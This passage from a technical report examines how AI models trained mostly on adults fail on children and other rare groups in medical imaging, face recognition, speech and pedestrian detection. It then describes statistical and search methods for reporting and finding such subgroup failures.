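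Hua and colleagues trained four models to recognise enlarged hearts, each on a different, mostly adult, dataset from Vietnam, Spain or the United States. They set each model's threshold using its own dataset, then ran it on X-rays of healthy children aged up to ten from a Vietnamese hospital, so any enlarged heart it reported was a false alarm. The false-alarm rate rose steadily as age fell for all four models, and Lu and colleagues reported a rate as high as 50% for children under two. Among healthy adults, the rate showed no consistent trend with age.

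The team also adjusted the contrast of the images, since children's X-rays often use less radiation and so look different. The false alarms remained, which makes anatomy the more likely cause. The test included no children with enlarged hearts, so it can't show how many real cases the models would miss.

### Adding children's scans

*Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies that applied models trained on adults to children. Eighteen reported worse results, usually with the worst for children under two. Some of the drop may be unrelated to age, because most models lose accuracy when used at a new hospital.

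The clearest evidence on scarcity comes from models that outline organs, which doctors use to plan radiotherapy. Researchers score these with the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2 × area that both outlines share ÷ sum of the two areas

A perfect outline scores 1. The table gives results from three of the reviewed studies, by teams led by Candemir (lungs), Kumar (organs) and Bermudez (brain).

| Task | Age | Adult model on adults | Adult model on children | Model adapted to or trained on children |
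|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs on X-ray | Under 2 | 0.954 | 0.368 | 0.860 |
| Lungs on X-ray | 2–10 | 0.954 | 0.832 | 0.925 |
| Lungs on X-ray | 11–17 | 0.954 | 0.938 | 0.945 |
| Seven organs on CT | 0–2 | 0.80–0.92 | 0.07–0.65 | 0.78 or higher |
| Brain on MRI | 2–4 | 0.715 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

Adapting the lung model improved its results enormously for infants but hardly at all for teenagers, because teenagers' lungs are already shaped like an adult's. Kumar's team had 459 children's scans and set aside 50 for testing, so at most about 400 were enough to turn a useless model into a good one. A model trained on adults and children together did as well on children as one trained on children alone.

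Oddly, the brain model trained on adults scored higher on children than on adults. Training on children's scans still improved its score on children, although the study had only 30 children and tested on about six. Further training on children alone lowered the model's score on adults from 0.715 to 0.698, and including adults in that training made this drop slightly smaller.

A team led by Hardie tested two systems that find lung nodules, which can be early signs of cancer. Both were trained on adults. The older system, which uses hand-designed features, found 83.9% of nodules in adults and 68.4% in children. The newer one, a deep network, found 95.5% in adults and 53.1% in children. As with the pedestrian detectors in the King's and Peking study, the system that did better on adults had the wider gap between adults and children. Here it also found a smaller share of children's nodules than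 the older system did.

Hardie's team attributed the gap to size, because the children's nodules averaged 5.4 millimetres across and the adults' 11.0. A test of a Siemens product in 12- to 18-year-olds supports this. The software found 39% of all nodules, but 68% once the researchers excluded those smaller than it was designed to find. These studies tested the systems without retraining them, so it remains unknown how much training on children's scans would help.

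Two exceptions in the review suggest that performance depends on how much the relevant body part differs from an adult's. One thyroid model did about as well on children as on adults, but the children's average age was 15.5. A program that outlines organs in the head and neck also worked equally well for both groups, provided the patients lay in a standard position.

### One product, two thresholds

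Developers who can't retrain a product can still change its threshold, the score above which it reports a finding. Lunit INSIGHT's threshold is 15%, which was chosen for adults. Shin and colleagues ran the software on 2,273 X-rays of children and found an accuracy of 87.5%, compared with the 97–99% that Lunit gives for adults. Even with enlarged hearts left out, it was wrong on about a quarter of the children aged two or under and about 3% of the older ones. The true gap could be somewhat larger, because the radiologist who supplied the correct answers had seen the software's output.

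In *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025), including a Lunit affiliate, tested a later version on 958 German children aged 2 to 14. It detected similar shares of the abnormal X-rays in both age groups, 88% at ages 2 to 6 and 86% at ages 7 to 14, but it wrongly flagged 26% of the younger children's normal X-rays and 10% of the older children's.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated the best threshold for children as 44.5%. In their sample, this would cut false alarms from 134 to about 58 but raise the number of missed abnormal X-rays from 25 to 40. Their method treats a percentage point of missed disease as equal in harm to a percentage point of false alarms. That weighting might be acceptable for a shadow that a doctor will check anyway, but it would be hard to defend for a collapsed lung.

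In a later study of the same product, which Laborie and colleagues summarise, Shin's team lowered the thresholds instead, for example to 11% for a collapsed lung. The software had found only half of the collapsed lungs in children aged two or under, and the lower threshold raised this to 60%. Changing a threshold can trade missed cases for false alarms, or the reverse, but it doesn't make the model better at telling the two kinds of image apart.

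### How many devices anyone has tested on children

A label that permits use in children doesn't mean that anyone tested the device on them. Boston Children's Hospital's *AI-enabled medical devices are burgeoning, but many haven't been tested in children* describes a review of 876 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had listed by March 2024. Of these, 149 had labels that explicitly covered children:

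| Evidence in the approval documents | Share of the 149 devices |
|---|---|
| Developers used children's data | 19% |
| Developers validated on adults only | 15% |
| No information | 66% |

About 28 devices, or 3% of the list, had documented data from children. Some of the two thirds whose documentation didn't address this may have had such data too.

*FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter definition and a longer list. Of 952 devices, 42 had a label that specifically covered patients under 18, and only five technologies were exclusively for children. Another 102 had generic wording such as "all ages", and none of those listed a registered clinical trial. About 60% of labels didn't mention age, so doctors can't tell from them whether the device is meant for children.

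The evidence for adults is also limited. By December 2025 the FDA had cleared 1,357 AI devices, and Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 to registered prospective trials. But a device validated on adults has at least some evidence to support using it on them. In 2022 the American College of Radiology warned of a likely harm to children: software that sorts scans by urgency could move a sick child down the queue because it had learned what emergencies look like in adults.

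### Faces: false matches and missed matches

Face recognition compares two pictures to estimate whether they show the same person. It can falsely match two different people or miss a match between two pictures of one person. A false match might let a stranger unlock a child's phone or lead police to the wrong teenager, while a missed match might delay a family at a border.

The US standards institute NIST tested 189 algorithms in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3: Demographic Effects* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019). False matches were more common among children and the elderly than among middle-aged adults, and most common among the youngest and oldest people. Children's faces also change as they grow, which is an additional cause of missed matches. A passport photograph taken at four is a poor likeness at eight. Training on more children could teach a model to tell them apart, but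 replacing old photographs sooner may do more to prevent missed matches.

Face detection is the step before recognition and only locates faces. In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) labelled 16,256 images from a standard test collection by perceived ethnicity and sex. They left out age, so their labels can't show whether detectors miss children's faces. Such a test is possible, because another team had already paid annotators to label the age, sex and skin tone of more than 35,000 faces from the same collection.

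Moussi and colleagues' experiment is still a useful model for research on age. They trained a detector repeatedly, leaving out one group each time, and compared how often it found faces from each group. It detected Black people's faces noticeably less well, and leaving Black people out of training widened the differences between groups more than leaving out any other ethnic group. Scarcity in the data probably doesn't fully explain the weaker detection of Black people's faces, because the Asian and Indian groups were also small, with White people making up 71% of the labelled images. A single annotator supplied all the labels.

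### A gap that one word could shrink

OpenAI researchers showed that the list of labels can matter as much as the training data. Their model was CLIP, which SemLT3D used to compare road users with class names. CLIP classifies a picture by picking the best match from a list of labels written by a developer. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) includes an audit on photographs of faces with known ages. The researchers included ordinary labels for people along with demeaning ones, such as "criminal" and the names of animals.

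CLIP gave a demeaning label to 35.0% of children aged 3 to 9, compared with 16.3% of people in their twenties. When the researchers added "child" to the available labels and changed nothing else, the rate fell to 4.3% for children aged 3 to 9 and from 29.5% to 14.7% for those aged 10 to 19. For people in their twenties, it fell only slightly, to 15.0%.

CLIP had to assign a label from the list, and the ordinary labels evidently fitted children badly. Adding "child" gave it a better option but didn't change how strongly it associated a child's face with "criminal", so a developer who later left "child" off the list would bring the problem back. CLIP is now an old model, but anyone who writes a list of classes for a newer one must also decide whether to include "child". The lack of a "child" class caused errors here, whereas in the nuScenes benchmark it hides them.

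### Speech

Speech recognition has a gap of the same kind. The usual measure is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

In *Kid-Whisper* (2023), Attia, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's speech model Whisper on a cleaned-up set of recordings of schoolchildren talking with a science tutor. This cut the error rate from 13.9% to 9.1% for the small version and from 13.2% to 8.6% for the medium one. The small version makes errors on about 3% of words when adults read audiobooks aloud, but reading is easier to transcribe than conversation, so age doesn't account for the whole difference.

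Before fine-tuning, the medium version was hardly better than the small one, despite being about three times its size. Fine-tuning on a few children's recordings helped more than the increase in size. Some of the gain may have come from learning the vocabulary of science lessons, but recognition also improved on other recordings of children.

Children's vocal tracts are shorter than adults', which raises the frequencies that distinguish one vowel from another. Younger children also mispronounce words, pause and start again. A model can learn these patterns from more recordings, but some words will be unclear even to a parent.

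### Why the causes are hard to separate

Scarcity and physical difference make each other worse, though they are often presented as competing explanations. A shortage of children in the training data does the most damage where adults are a poor substitute for them. The adult data behind the first lung model presumably represented teenagers no better than infants, yet the model outlined teenagers' lungs almost perfectly.

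| Task | How children differ | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Outlining organs | Shape and proportions | A few hundred children's scans or fewer |
| Judging heart size | Different normal range | Untested here; the model needs age or children's examples |
| Finding lung nodules | Smaller targets | Thinner CT slices |
| Labelling faces with CLIP | No suitable label on the list | Adding "child" |
| Transcribing speech | Higher voices, less fluent speech | Fine-tuning on children |

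The slice result comes from the Siemens test, in which the software found 39% of nodules in scans with 1-millimetre slices and 26% in scans with 3-millimetre slices. Thinner slices give the software more detail, as a sharper camera would in a car.

A pedestrian detector faces a mix of these problems. A distant child, like a small nodule, takes up little of the image. A crouching child at close range is clearly visible but, like an infant's lung, has a different shape from the adult examples in the training data.

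## How average scores hide a failing group

A detector's overall miss rate is an average of its miss rates on each group, with larger groups counting for more:

overall miss rate = sum over all groups of (group's share of the test set × group's miss rate)

In the King's and Peking study of eight detectors, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, counted 19,524 adults and 591 children, so children made up 2.94% of the total. The detectors missed 23.75% of adults and 43.89% of children on average, which gives:

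0.9706 × 23.75% + 0.0294 × 43.89% = 24.3%

Changing only the children's miss rate hardly moves the result:

| Children missed | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|
| None | 23.1% |
| 23.75%, the same as adults | 23.75% |
| 43.89%, as measured | 24.3% |
| All | 26.0% |

With 33 adults for every child, a detector that missed every child would have an overall miss rate only about three points higher than one that found every child. A developer who cuts the adult miss rate by one point can let the children's rate rise by 33 points without changing the overall rate.

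Two of the detectors show how misleading the overall miss rate can be. Calculated from the results for each group, it is 34.0% for MGAN and 15.2% for RetinaNet. Switching from MGAN to RetinaNet would cut the overall rate by more than half, but the share of children missed would fall only from 46.5% to 44.3%.

### Averaging, merging and leaving out

Averaging over all examples can also hide a gap that appears only in some conditions. By day, the eight detectors missed men and women about equally often (17.2% and 17.3%). At night they missed 33.2% of men and 36.6% of women, a gap that was statistically significant for six of the eight. Over all images, the average gap was 1.2 points and not significant. Splitting the results by sex alone, or by light alone, would not show that women fared worse at night.

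mAP averages over classes, which gives a rare group more weight only if the group has its own label. Otherwise, the larger groups in its class outweigh it. The effect is easiest to calculate for recall. In the nuScenes benchmark, missing every child would lower recall for the merged "pedestrian" class by at most 0.9 points, and average recall over the ten classes by at most 0.09 points. If "child" were an eleventh class, the same failure could lower the average by nine points.

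Even with separate labels, one average can hide very different results. The 3D detector CCF scores 79.8 on common classes and 9.2 on rare ones. Its overall mAP is 47.1, the same as that of a detector that scored 47.1 on every class. Ma and colleagues publish the separate results, though they still use overall mAP for their headline comparison. An average over classes also gives debris the same weight as children, which few people would choose deliberately.

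The nuScenes benchmark leaves out wheelchair users, so a detector could miss all of them without lowering its average score. Anyone can still score children and wheelchair users separately, because the dataset labels both. If a dataset lacks such labels, someone has to notice the group and label it before it can be scored.

### Hidden stratification

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) use "hidden stratification" to mean the presence of unrecognised subgroups within a class. These subgroups can affect a model's training, its measured performance and the patients who depend on it.

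Their most controlled test used CIFAR-100, which has 60,000 photographs in 20 broad classes, each made up of five equally common subclasses. They trained a model on the broad classes only, then measured its accuracy on each subclass. Accuracy on the worst subclasses was more than 30 percentage points lower than on their broad class. When the researchers shuffled the subclass labels at random, the variance in accuracy between subclasses dropped by 66% on average, so chance explains only part of the differences. Scarcity doesn't explain the rest, since the subclasses were equally common.

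The researchers then deliberately degraded the training data for two subclasses. In one version they removed three quarters of the subclass's images, and in another they mislabeled a quarter of its images.

| What they measured | Full data | Images removed | Labels corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 78% | 64% | 73% |
| All marine mammals | 69% | 65% | 67% |
| Mountains | 90% | 71% | 73% |
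| Broad class containing mountains | 87% | 82% | 82% |

The first version changed only the number of dolphin images, so the 14-point drop is good evidence that scarcity can cause a gap. A developer who looked only at the overall score for marine mammals would have seen a four-point drop.

A model for detecting hip fractures in medical images found 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 91.1% of the 81 cervical ones (breaks in the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. Cervical fractures were 13% of the cases but, by these figures, about seven of the twelve misses.

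Rarity mattered less in MURA, a set of bone and joint X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". The team measured a model's AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random abnormal image above a random normal one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC was 0.98 on images with metal implants and 0.76 on images with degenerative joint disease, although implants were about a quarter as common. Metal is easy to see on an X-ray, whereas joint disease is subtle, and the original labels marked only 60% of the joint disease cases as abnormal. The team thought this gap was unlikely to harm patients because degenerative disease is rarely urgent.

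In the most serious case, a radiologist looked through the errors of a widely copied chest X-ray model and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert as treatment. The radiologist then labelled the test images by whether they showed a drain.

| Collapsed lungs | AUC | Share found when half of the healthy images raise a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
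| All | 0.87 | 94% |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 99% |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 85% |

The model had apparently learned to look for the chest drain used to treat a collapsed lung. An untreated collapsed lung can kill, but the overall score came mostly from patients with drains. Doctors had already diagnosed and treated these patients, so an alert could no longer help them.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues put the share of cases with drains at 80%, which may be too high. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) lists drains in 63% of the collapsed-lung images in the same dataset's test set. If Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared both subgroups with the same images of patients without collapsed lungs, the overall AUC of 0.87 is a weighted average of 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without, which implies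 that about 60% of cases had drains.

### What later studies found

Newer models can still have this problem. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six models trained on X-rays and text. Five scored better on collapsed lungs with drains than on those without, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a measure based on precision and recall. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, did not, but this is weak evidence that it avoids the problem, because on another dataset it detected collapsed lungs no better than chance.

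Pedersen and colleagues trained a new final stage for one of the six, MedCLIP, and found a much smaller gap, between an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. This result is hard to interpret because a model had supplied the drain labels for patients without a collapsed lung, and three of the five images the researchers examined showed a drain that the label had missed.

A commercial product did better in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021). The software was trained to recognise 124 separate findings, including drains, and was no worse at finding collapsed lungs when there was no drain, within a margin of 0.05 in AUC. Its performance dropped most for patients who were not upright, the only tested subgroup without a label in the training data. This fits the idea that labelling subgroups helps, though collapsed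 lungs are also harder to see in those patients. Several of the researchers worked for the vendor, and the test images came from the same sources as the training images. The test set included only 65 ordinary collapsed lungs and 39 of the more dangerous "tension" type without a drain.

Labels for a hidden subgroup don't always have to come from specialists. In *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (2023), non-experts labelled drains in 3,709 images of collapsed lungs. Knowing which labels to add is harder. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) used an automatic search to find groups of chest X-rays on which a model was less than 60% accurate, although it was about 90% accurate on most groups. Splitting the same images by recorded details such as age, sex and other illnesses had not revealed any group with accuracy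 that low.

### What 41 children can show

Once a group has a label, the next difficulty is its size. A common formula for the 95% confidence interval of a miss rate is:

miss rate ± 1.96 × √(miss rate × (1 − miss rate) ÷ n)

Here n is the number of people in the group. If a detector misses 8 of 41 children, roughly the number of children in Brandão's test set, its measured miss rate is 19.5%, and the formula gives an interval from 7% to 32%. The Wilson interval, which works better for small groups, runs from 10% to 34%.

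The gap between two groups is even less certain. If the same detector misses 71 of 548 adults, or 13%, the gap is 6.5 points, with an interval from about −6 to 19. The detector could therefore be much worse on children or somewhat better on them. Sourget and colleagues had the same problem with Asian patients and patients aged 18 to 25, whose results were often extreme but were based on few cases of each disease.

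When a detector misses nobody, the simple formula gives an interval of zero width, wrongly implying that 41 successes prove the detector never fails. A better upper limit is the highest true miss rate that would still give no misses 5% of the time. If each child is missed independently with probability p, the chance of no misses among n children is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for groups of more than 30 patients.

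| Independent children, none missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 41 | 7% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A developer needs to test on more than 300 children, because even a good detector may miss one. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance of finding all 300. If it misses one, the developer needs about 475 children in total to show a miss rate under 1%.

Detectors are far from meeting such targets on single images, since the best ones in Li and colleagues' study missed a quarter of the children. The targets matter more for a complete car, because its maker would like to claim that it almost never fails to detect a child in time to stop.

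The rule also assumes that the cases are independent, and repeated images of one child are not. A common correction divides the number of images by:

1 + (images per child − 1) × correlation between images of the same child

A test set might have 3,000 images of 100 children, 30 of each, with a correlation of 0.5 between results for the same child. The divisor is then 15.5, so the images are equivalent to about 194 independent ones. If the model missed none, the upper bound on the miss rate would be about 1.5%, whereas the uncorrected rule would give 0.1%. But without any misses, the analyst can't estimate the correlation from the data and has to assume a value. It is safer to count each child once, as found or not found in time to brake. If all 100 were found in time, the upper bound would be 3%.

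Upper bounds on miss rates are a poor way to compare groups. If a detector finds all of 300 children and all of 3,000 adults, the rule of three gives upper bounds of 1% and 0.1%, but the difference reflects only how many people the developer tested. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule for this reason, and adds that combining several bounds makes the result even more pessimistic. The rule also does not correct for an unrepresentative test. Testing 3,000 children in daylight, for example, shows little about how well the detector finds children at night.

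### Borrowing strength from other groups

Statisticians can make a small group's estimate steadier by combining it with results from other groups. One method, often called shrinkage or partial pooling, pulls the group's own miss rate towards the average:

estimate = w × group's own rate + (1 − w) × average rate, where w = n ÷ (n + k)

The constant k controls how strongly a group's estimate is pulled toward the overall average, and analysts usually set it by how much the groups differ. Suppose a detector misses 24% of pedestrians on average and 9 of 15 wheelchair users, or 60%. With k = 30, the weight w on the wheelchair users' own rate is 15/(15 + 30), or one third, and their estimated miss rate is 36%.

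This is a sensible estimate if there was no reason beforehand to expect wheelchair users to differ from other groups. But there may be a strong reason, since training on the standard nuScenes classes can teach a detector to treat wheelchair users as background. In that case 60% is probably closer to the truth, and pooling hides the failure much as the overall average did.

A more detailed model could use data on all pedestrians to estimate how the miss rate depends on a person's height in pixels, visibility and lighting, with a separate term for being a child. Data on distant adults would then help to estimate the effect of small size. This assumes that size affects the detection of children and adults equally, which nobody has established.

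Analysts can also use evidence from outside the test, such as results for an earlier version of the detector. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for doing so openly when a group shows no failures. It advises that "it is better to be candid than conservative", because deliberately cautious figures can backfire in later calculations. But the outside evidence for a safety claim usually comes from the company that wants to make the claim. Publishing the raw counts beside any adjusted estimate lets readers judge how much of the estimate comes from the group's own test results.

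### Why developers still need one number

For a developer choosing between two versions of a detector, an overall score is more precise than a score for a small group. In Li and colleagues' data, an overall miss rate of 24% has a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, compared with about 4 points for the miss rate among children.

Subgroup results can also mislead. Suppose a detector's true miss rate is 20% for every group, and a report tests it on 20 groups of 41 people each. By chance alone, the worst group would typically show a miss rate of about 32%. A developer who rushed to fix that group would be responding to chance variation, and a critic who quoted the figure would misrepresent the detector.

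These are good reasons to keep overall scores for comparing systems. They don't justify publishing only an overall score, because detectors that improve on adults may barely improve on children, as MGAN and RetinaNet show. The extra information needed is modest. Here is what a fuller report on Faster R-CNN could look like, with the intervals calculated from Li and colleagues' counts and miss rates:

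| Group | Labelled people | Missed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20,115 | 5.9% | 5.5–6.2% |
| Adults | 19,524 | 5.2% | 4.9–5.6% |
| Children by day | 520 | 25.0% | 21–29% |
| Children at night | 71 | 33.8% | 24–45% |
| Wheelchair users | Not counted separately | Unknown | Unknown |

The table is strong evidence that the detector does worse on children than on adults. It does worst on children at night, but the interval for that group overlaps with the one for children by day, so the table is only weak evidence that darkness makes the detector worse on children. If some children appear in several images, the true intervals are wider, so a report should give the number of different people as well as the number of boxes.

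Developers should also choose the groups before they see the results, which makes it harder to pick groups with flattering results or mistake a chance result for a discovery. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises marking the relevant subsets within the test set, which requires recording the details that define them, such as a patient's sex or the scanner used.

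Such reports already exist in medicine. Tang, Seah and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance*, tested whether chest X-ray software could determine if a tube was placed correctly. They gave counts and intervals for types of tube with between 37 and 243 cases, and identified the weakest result, which was for thin lines that enter through a vein in the arm. They also reported that they couldn't test feeding tubes with guidewires, because there were too few, or whether the software would detect a misplaced tracheostomy tube, because every one in the data was in the right place.

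## How developers can find rare categories before harm occurs

A developer can report a separate miss rate for a group, such as wheelchair users, only after thinking of the group and finding enough of its members in the recordings. This means searching millions of unlabelled images. To find groups that nobody has thought of, developers can use software to search for patterns in a model's errors or for objects in the recordings that are unlike the rest.

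### Listing people by the harm an error would do them

Thinking of a dangerous category in advance usually takes less work than discovering it with software. ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard, covers harm that a vehicle causes while every part works as designed, for example because its detector can't recognise a person. Developers who follow it sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, then try to reduce both the known and unknown hazards.

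Developers can list rare categories by starting from people and situations instead of a dataset's classes. Each entry states who could be in a car's path, what the software could get wrong about them and what injury could follow.

Developers can start with injury records, but these mostly count people hit by human drivers, and software can fail in situations that drivers handle. A driver can see that someone is moving backwards in a wheelchair, as Treviranus's friend does, so developers would find no reason in crash records to test for it. Records also leave out people who avoid a dangerous junction. Wheelchair users could point out other situations, such as a person travelling along the road because the kerb has no ramp.

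### Searching recordings for a named group

Developers can search unlabelled recordings by text. A model such as CLIP converts images and phrases into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that matching images and phrases have similar embeddings. The developer computes the image embeddings once, types "person using a wheelchair" and gets the images ranked by similarity to the phrase.

*SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) combines 423,798 images from 11 driving datasets to measure how well such searches work. Annotators spent eight months checking every image for 90 rare classes, including wheelchairs, strollers and people with sticks or crutches. The dataset has no class for children, so developers can't use its labels to test searches for children.

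The best of eight models had a mean average precision of 14.3% for text queries. The highest score from any model was 18.1% for construction workers, 18.7% for police and 16.6% for people with sticks or crutches. Searching with five example pictures instead of text worked less well, and the best mean was 8.3%. Some mistakes were easy to understand, such as returning medical vehicles in a search for medical staff.

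Even a poor search saves a lot of work. If 100 test images show a given class, the best model's first 100 results would contain about 18 of them, based on its average across all classes. A random 100 of the roughly 79,000 test images would contain about 0.13 on average. Training on the new labels raised one model's mean AP from 9.1% to 12.1%.

Search results make a biased test set. A person in a wheelchair who fills a third of the picture will probably rank above one who is far away or half hidden by a van. If a developer tests a detector only on the people a search found, the measured miss rate will probably be too low.

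Another approach is to run several detectors that accept class names as text. *Mcity Data Engine* (Bogdoll, Ananta and colleagues, 2025) used five of them to find pedestrians and cyclists in footage from junctions in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and accepted a detection only if three agreed. On labelled images, each detector had found between 25% and 44% of these people, with an average of 32%. If each had an independent 32% chance of finding a given person, at least three would find her 19% of the time, and at least one would find her 85% of the time. Real detectors tend to miss the same people, so the true difference is smaller. Still, for a rare group it makes sense to accept a detection from even one detector and have a person discard the false alarms.

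Bogdoll and colleagues also kept only images with several pedestrians or cyclists, which removed 99.34% of the footage. This filter lowers the cost of labelling each person, but it would discard images of a wheelchair user crossing alone.

Some searches are for events, such as a child running out from behind a parked car. *RefAV* (Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, 2025) uses a language model to turn a description into a short program built from simple tests, such as "turning" or "accelerating". The program filters the tracks that perception software has already produced. *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an entry in a competition on the RefAV benchmark, adds tests that use a vision-language model to check details in the images, such as whether something hides a pedestrian or what she is carrying.

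Cao and colleagues list a highest balanced accuracy of 80.75% for picking the right recordings. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of matching recordings that the program accepts and the share of other recordings that it rejects. If both shares are 80% and 10 of 10,000 recordings show the event, the program would return 8 of the 10 along with 1,998 others, so a reviewer would watch about 250 recordings for each one that shows the event. Filtering tracks also can't return a child whom the tracking software never found.

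### Discovering groups that nobody has named

Slice discovery is an automatic search for hidden stratification, the unrecognised subgroups described in the previous section. A slice is a set of examples with something in common, and the aim is to find slices on which a model does badly. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, do this in three steps:

1. Embed: convert each labelled image into an embedding, using a model that also embeds text.
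2. Slice: group images that have similar embeddings and also share the same true label and the same prediction. One group might be images of collapsed lungs that the model calls healthy.
3. Describe: find phrases whose embeddings are closest to the group's. For the collapsed lungs, a good result would be "no chest drain".

In tests on 1,235 cases with a known weak group, the method found the group in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and gave its exact name in 35%. In the cases built around rare groups, those groups made up between 1% and 10% of their class. Children, at 0.9% of the merged pedestrian class in nuScenes, would be rarer than any of those groups.

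Newer methods score higher on small sets of known problems. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses models that first predict concepts a person can understand, such as "blonde hair", and base the final answer on those concepts. Among the ten most typical images in each discovered slice, 78% to 100% belonged to the known group with this method, compared with 41% to 86% with Domino. For every method, this test is easier than real use because it uses the correct answer to pick the best-matching slice, whereas a developer would have to choose among all the slices without that answer.

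CB-SLICE can also suggest that scarcity caused an error. If a model recognises every concept correctly but still gives the wrong answer, the combination of concepts may be rare in its training data. For example, a model that classified faces by sex made errors on men with blond hair. However, someone has to supply the list of concepts, and if the list doesn't include mobility aids, the method can't identify one as the cause.

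These tests used models that classify whole images. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapted slice discovery to object detectors, which may miss just one person in a picture of ten. A language model generates descriptions of possible weaknesses, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A vision-language model then scores how well each object fits the description, and the program keeps the description if errors become more common as the fit improves.

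Three researchers defined a list of 21 weaknesses of ordinary detectors by hand. The method proposed 102 slices. Of these, 74% matched a weakness on the list, and together they covered 90% of it. An earlier method, *HiBug2* (2025), which combines simple tags such as colour and pose, proposed 3,666 slices in the same test, but 36% of them matched and they covered 71% of the list. A language model judged the matches. The researchers also corrected every detector error outside their list, which made the weaknesses easier to find than they would be in practice.

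Most of Zhang and colleagues' success came from weaknesses that a language model had proposed in advance from general knowledge. With these alone, 62% of the top ten examples were correct, compared with 21% with only patterns drawn from the images and 73% with both. This supports listing hazards first, although people with first-hand experience of the hazards may well think of some that a language model does not.

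A developer also has to interpret the slices. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) reports an experiment in which people looked at discovered slices and guessed what the model got wrong. They could often describe what most images in a slice had in common, but the model didn't necessarily do badly on all images that fitted the description. Different people also drew different conclusions from the same slice. It is therefore best for developers to treat a slice as a suggestion, which they can test on newly labelled examples.

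Searching for a model's weaknesses only along dimensions chosen beforehand makes the results easier to interpret. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) applies this approach to pedestrian detection. It warns that small size can dominate the search, so a developer who doesn't control for size may learn nothing new about children.

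### Finding unusual objects instead of errors

Labelling everything a fleet records would cost too much, so developers have to choose what to label. A common method is to train several detectors from different random starting points and label the objects on which their confidence scores differ most.

Detectors can disagree about an object because they have seen few similar ones, or because it is too distant or hidden to identify. More labels should help in the first case but help little in the second. Jiang, Najibi and colleagues at Waymo tried to separate these causes in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (2022).

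Their main method ignores disagreement. It takes the numbers that a detector computes internally for each object it finds, and fits a second model that estimates how densely other objects cluster around those numbers. The score is:

rareness = −log(estimated density)

An object in a region with density 0.1 scores 2.3, and one in a region with density 0.0001 scores 9.2. People then label the highest-scoring objects.

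For the test, the researchers started with labels for 10% of a public Waymo dataset and chose another 1,268 vehicles to label, about 3% of the rest. They used vehicles over seven metres long as a stand-in for rare objects.

| How they chose vehicles to label | Share over seven metres long |
|---|---|
| At random | 2.6% |
| Detectors disagree | 13.7% |
| Detectors disagree, leaving out distant vehicles and those with few lidar points | 24.6% |
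| Low density | 30.6% |
| Low density, with the same vehicles left out | 31.9% |

The new labels raised AP for long vehicles by 31% in relative terms compared with a standard method that started with the same labels and let a model label the rest. The researchers also tried using the true labels to choose the vehicles on which the detector did worst. This gave an AP of 34.1 for long vehicles, slightly below the 35.5 from random choice, presumably because many of those vehicles were impossible to see well.

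Choosing the vehicles that the detector judged largest gave 49.8, compared with 48.3 for low density under the same conditions. When the developer knows what to look for, a direct search can therefore do as well as a general search for rarity.

The method may transfer poorly to children. Jiang and colleagues tested it only on vehicles, and children resemble adults, so children's density scores may not stand out. A bigger worry is the filter for poor visibility, which excludes any object that is more than 50 metres away or has 200 or fewer lidar points. Children in nuScenes have 4.7 points on average. Waymo's lidar differs from the one in nuScenes, but a developer who copied the filter could discard most of the children.

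Density also doesn't measure moral weight. The rarest objects in the Waymo data included truck loading ramps and boxes that annotators had drawn wrongly, so someone still has to decide which unusual objects matter.

### Making examples

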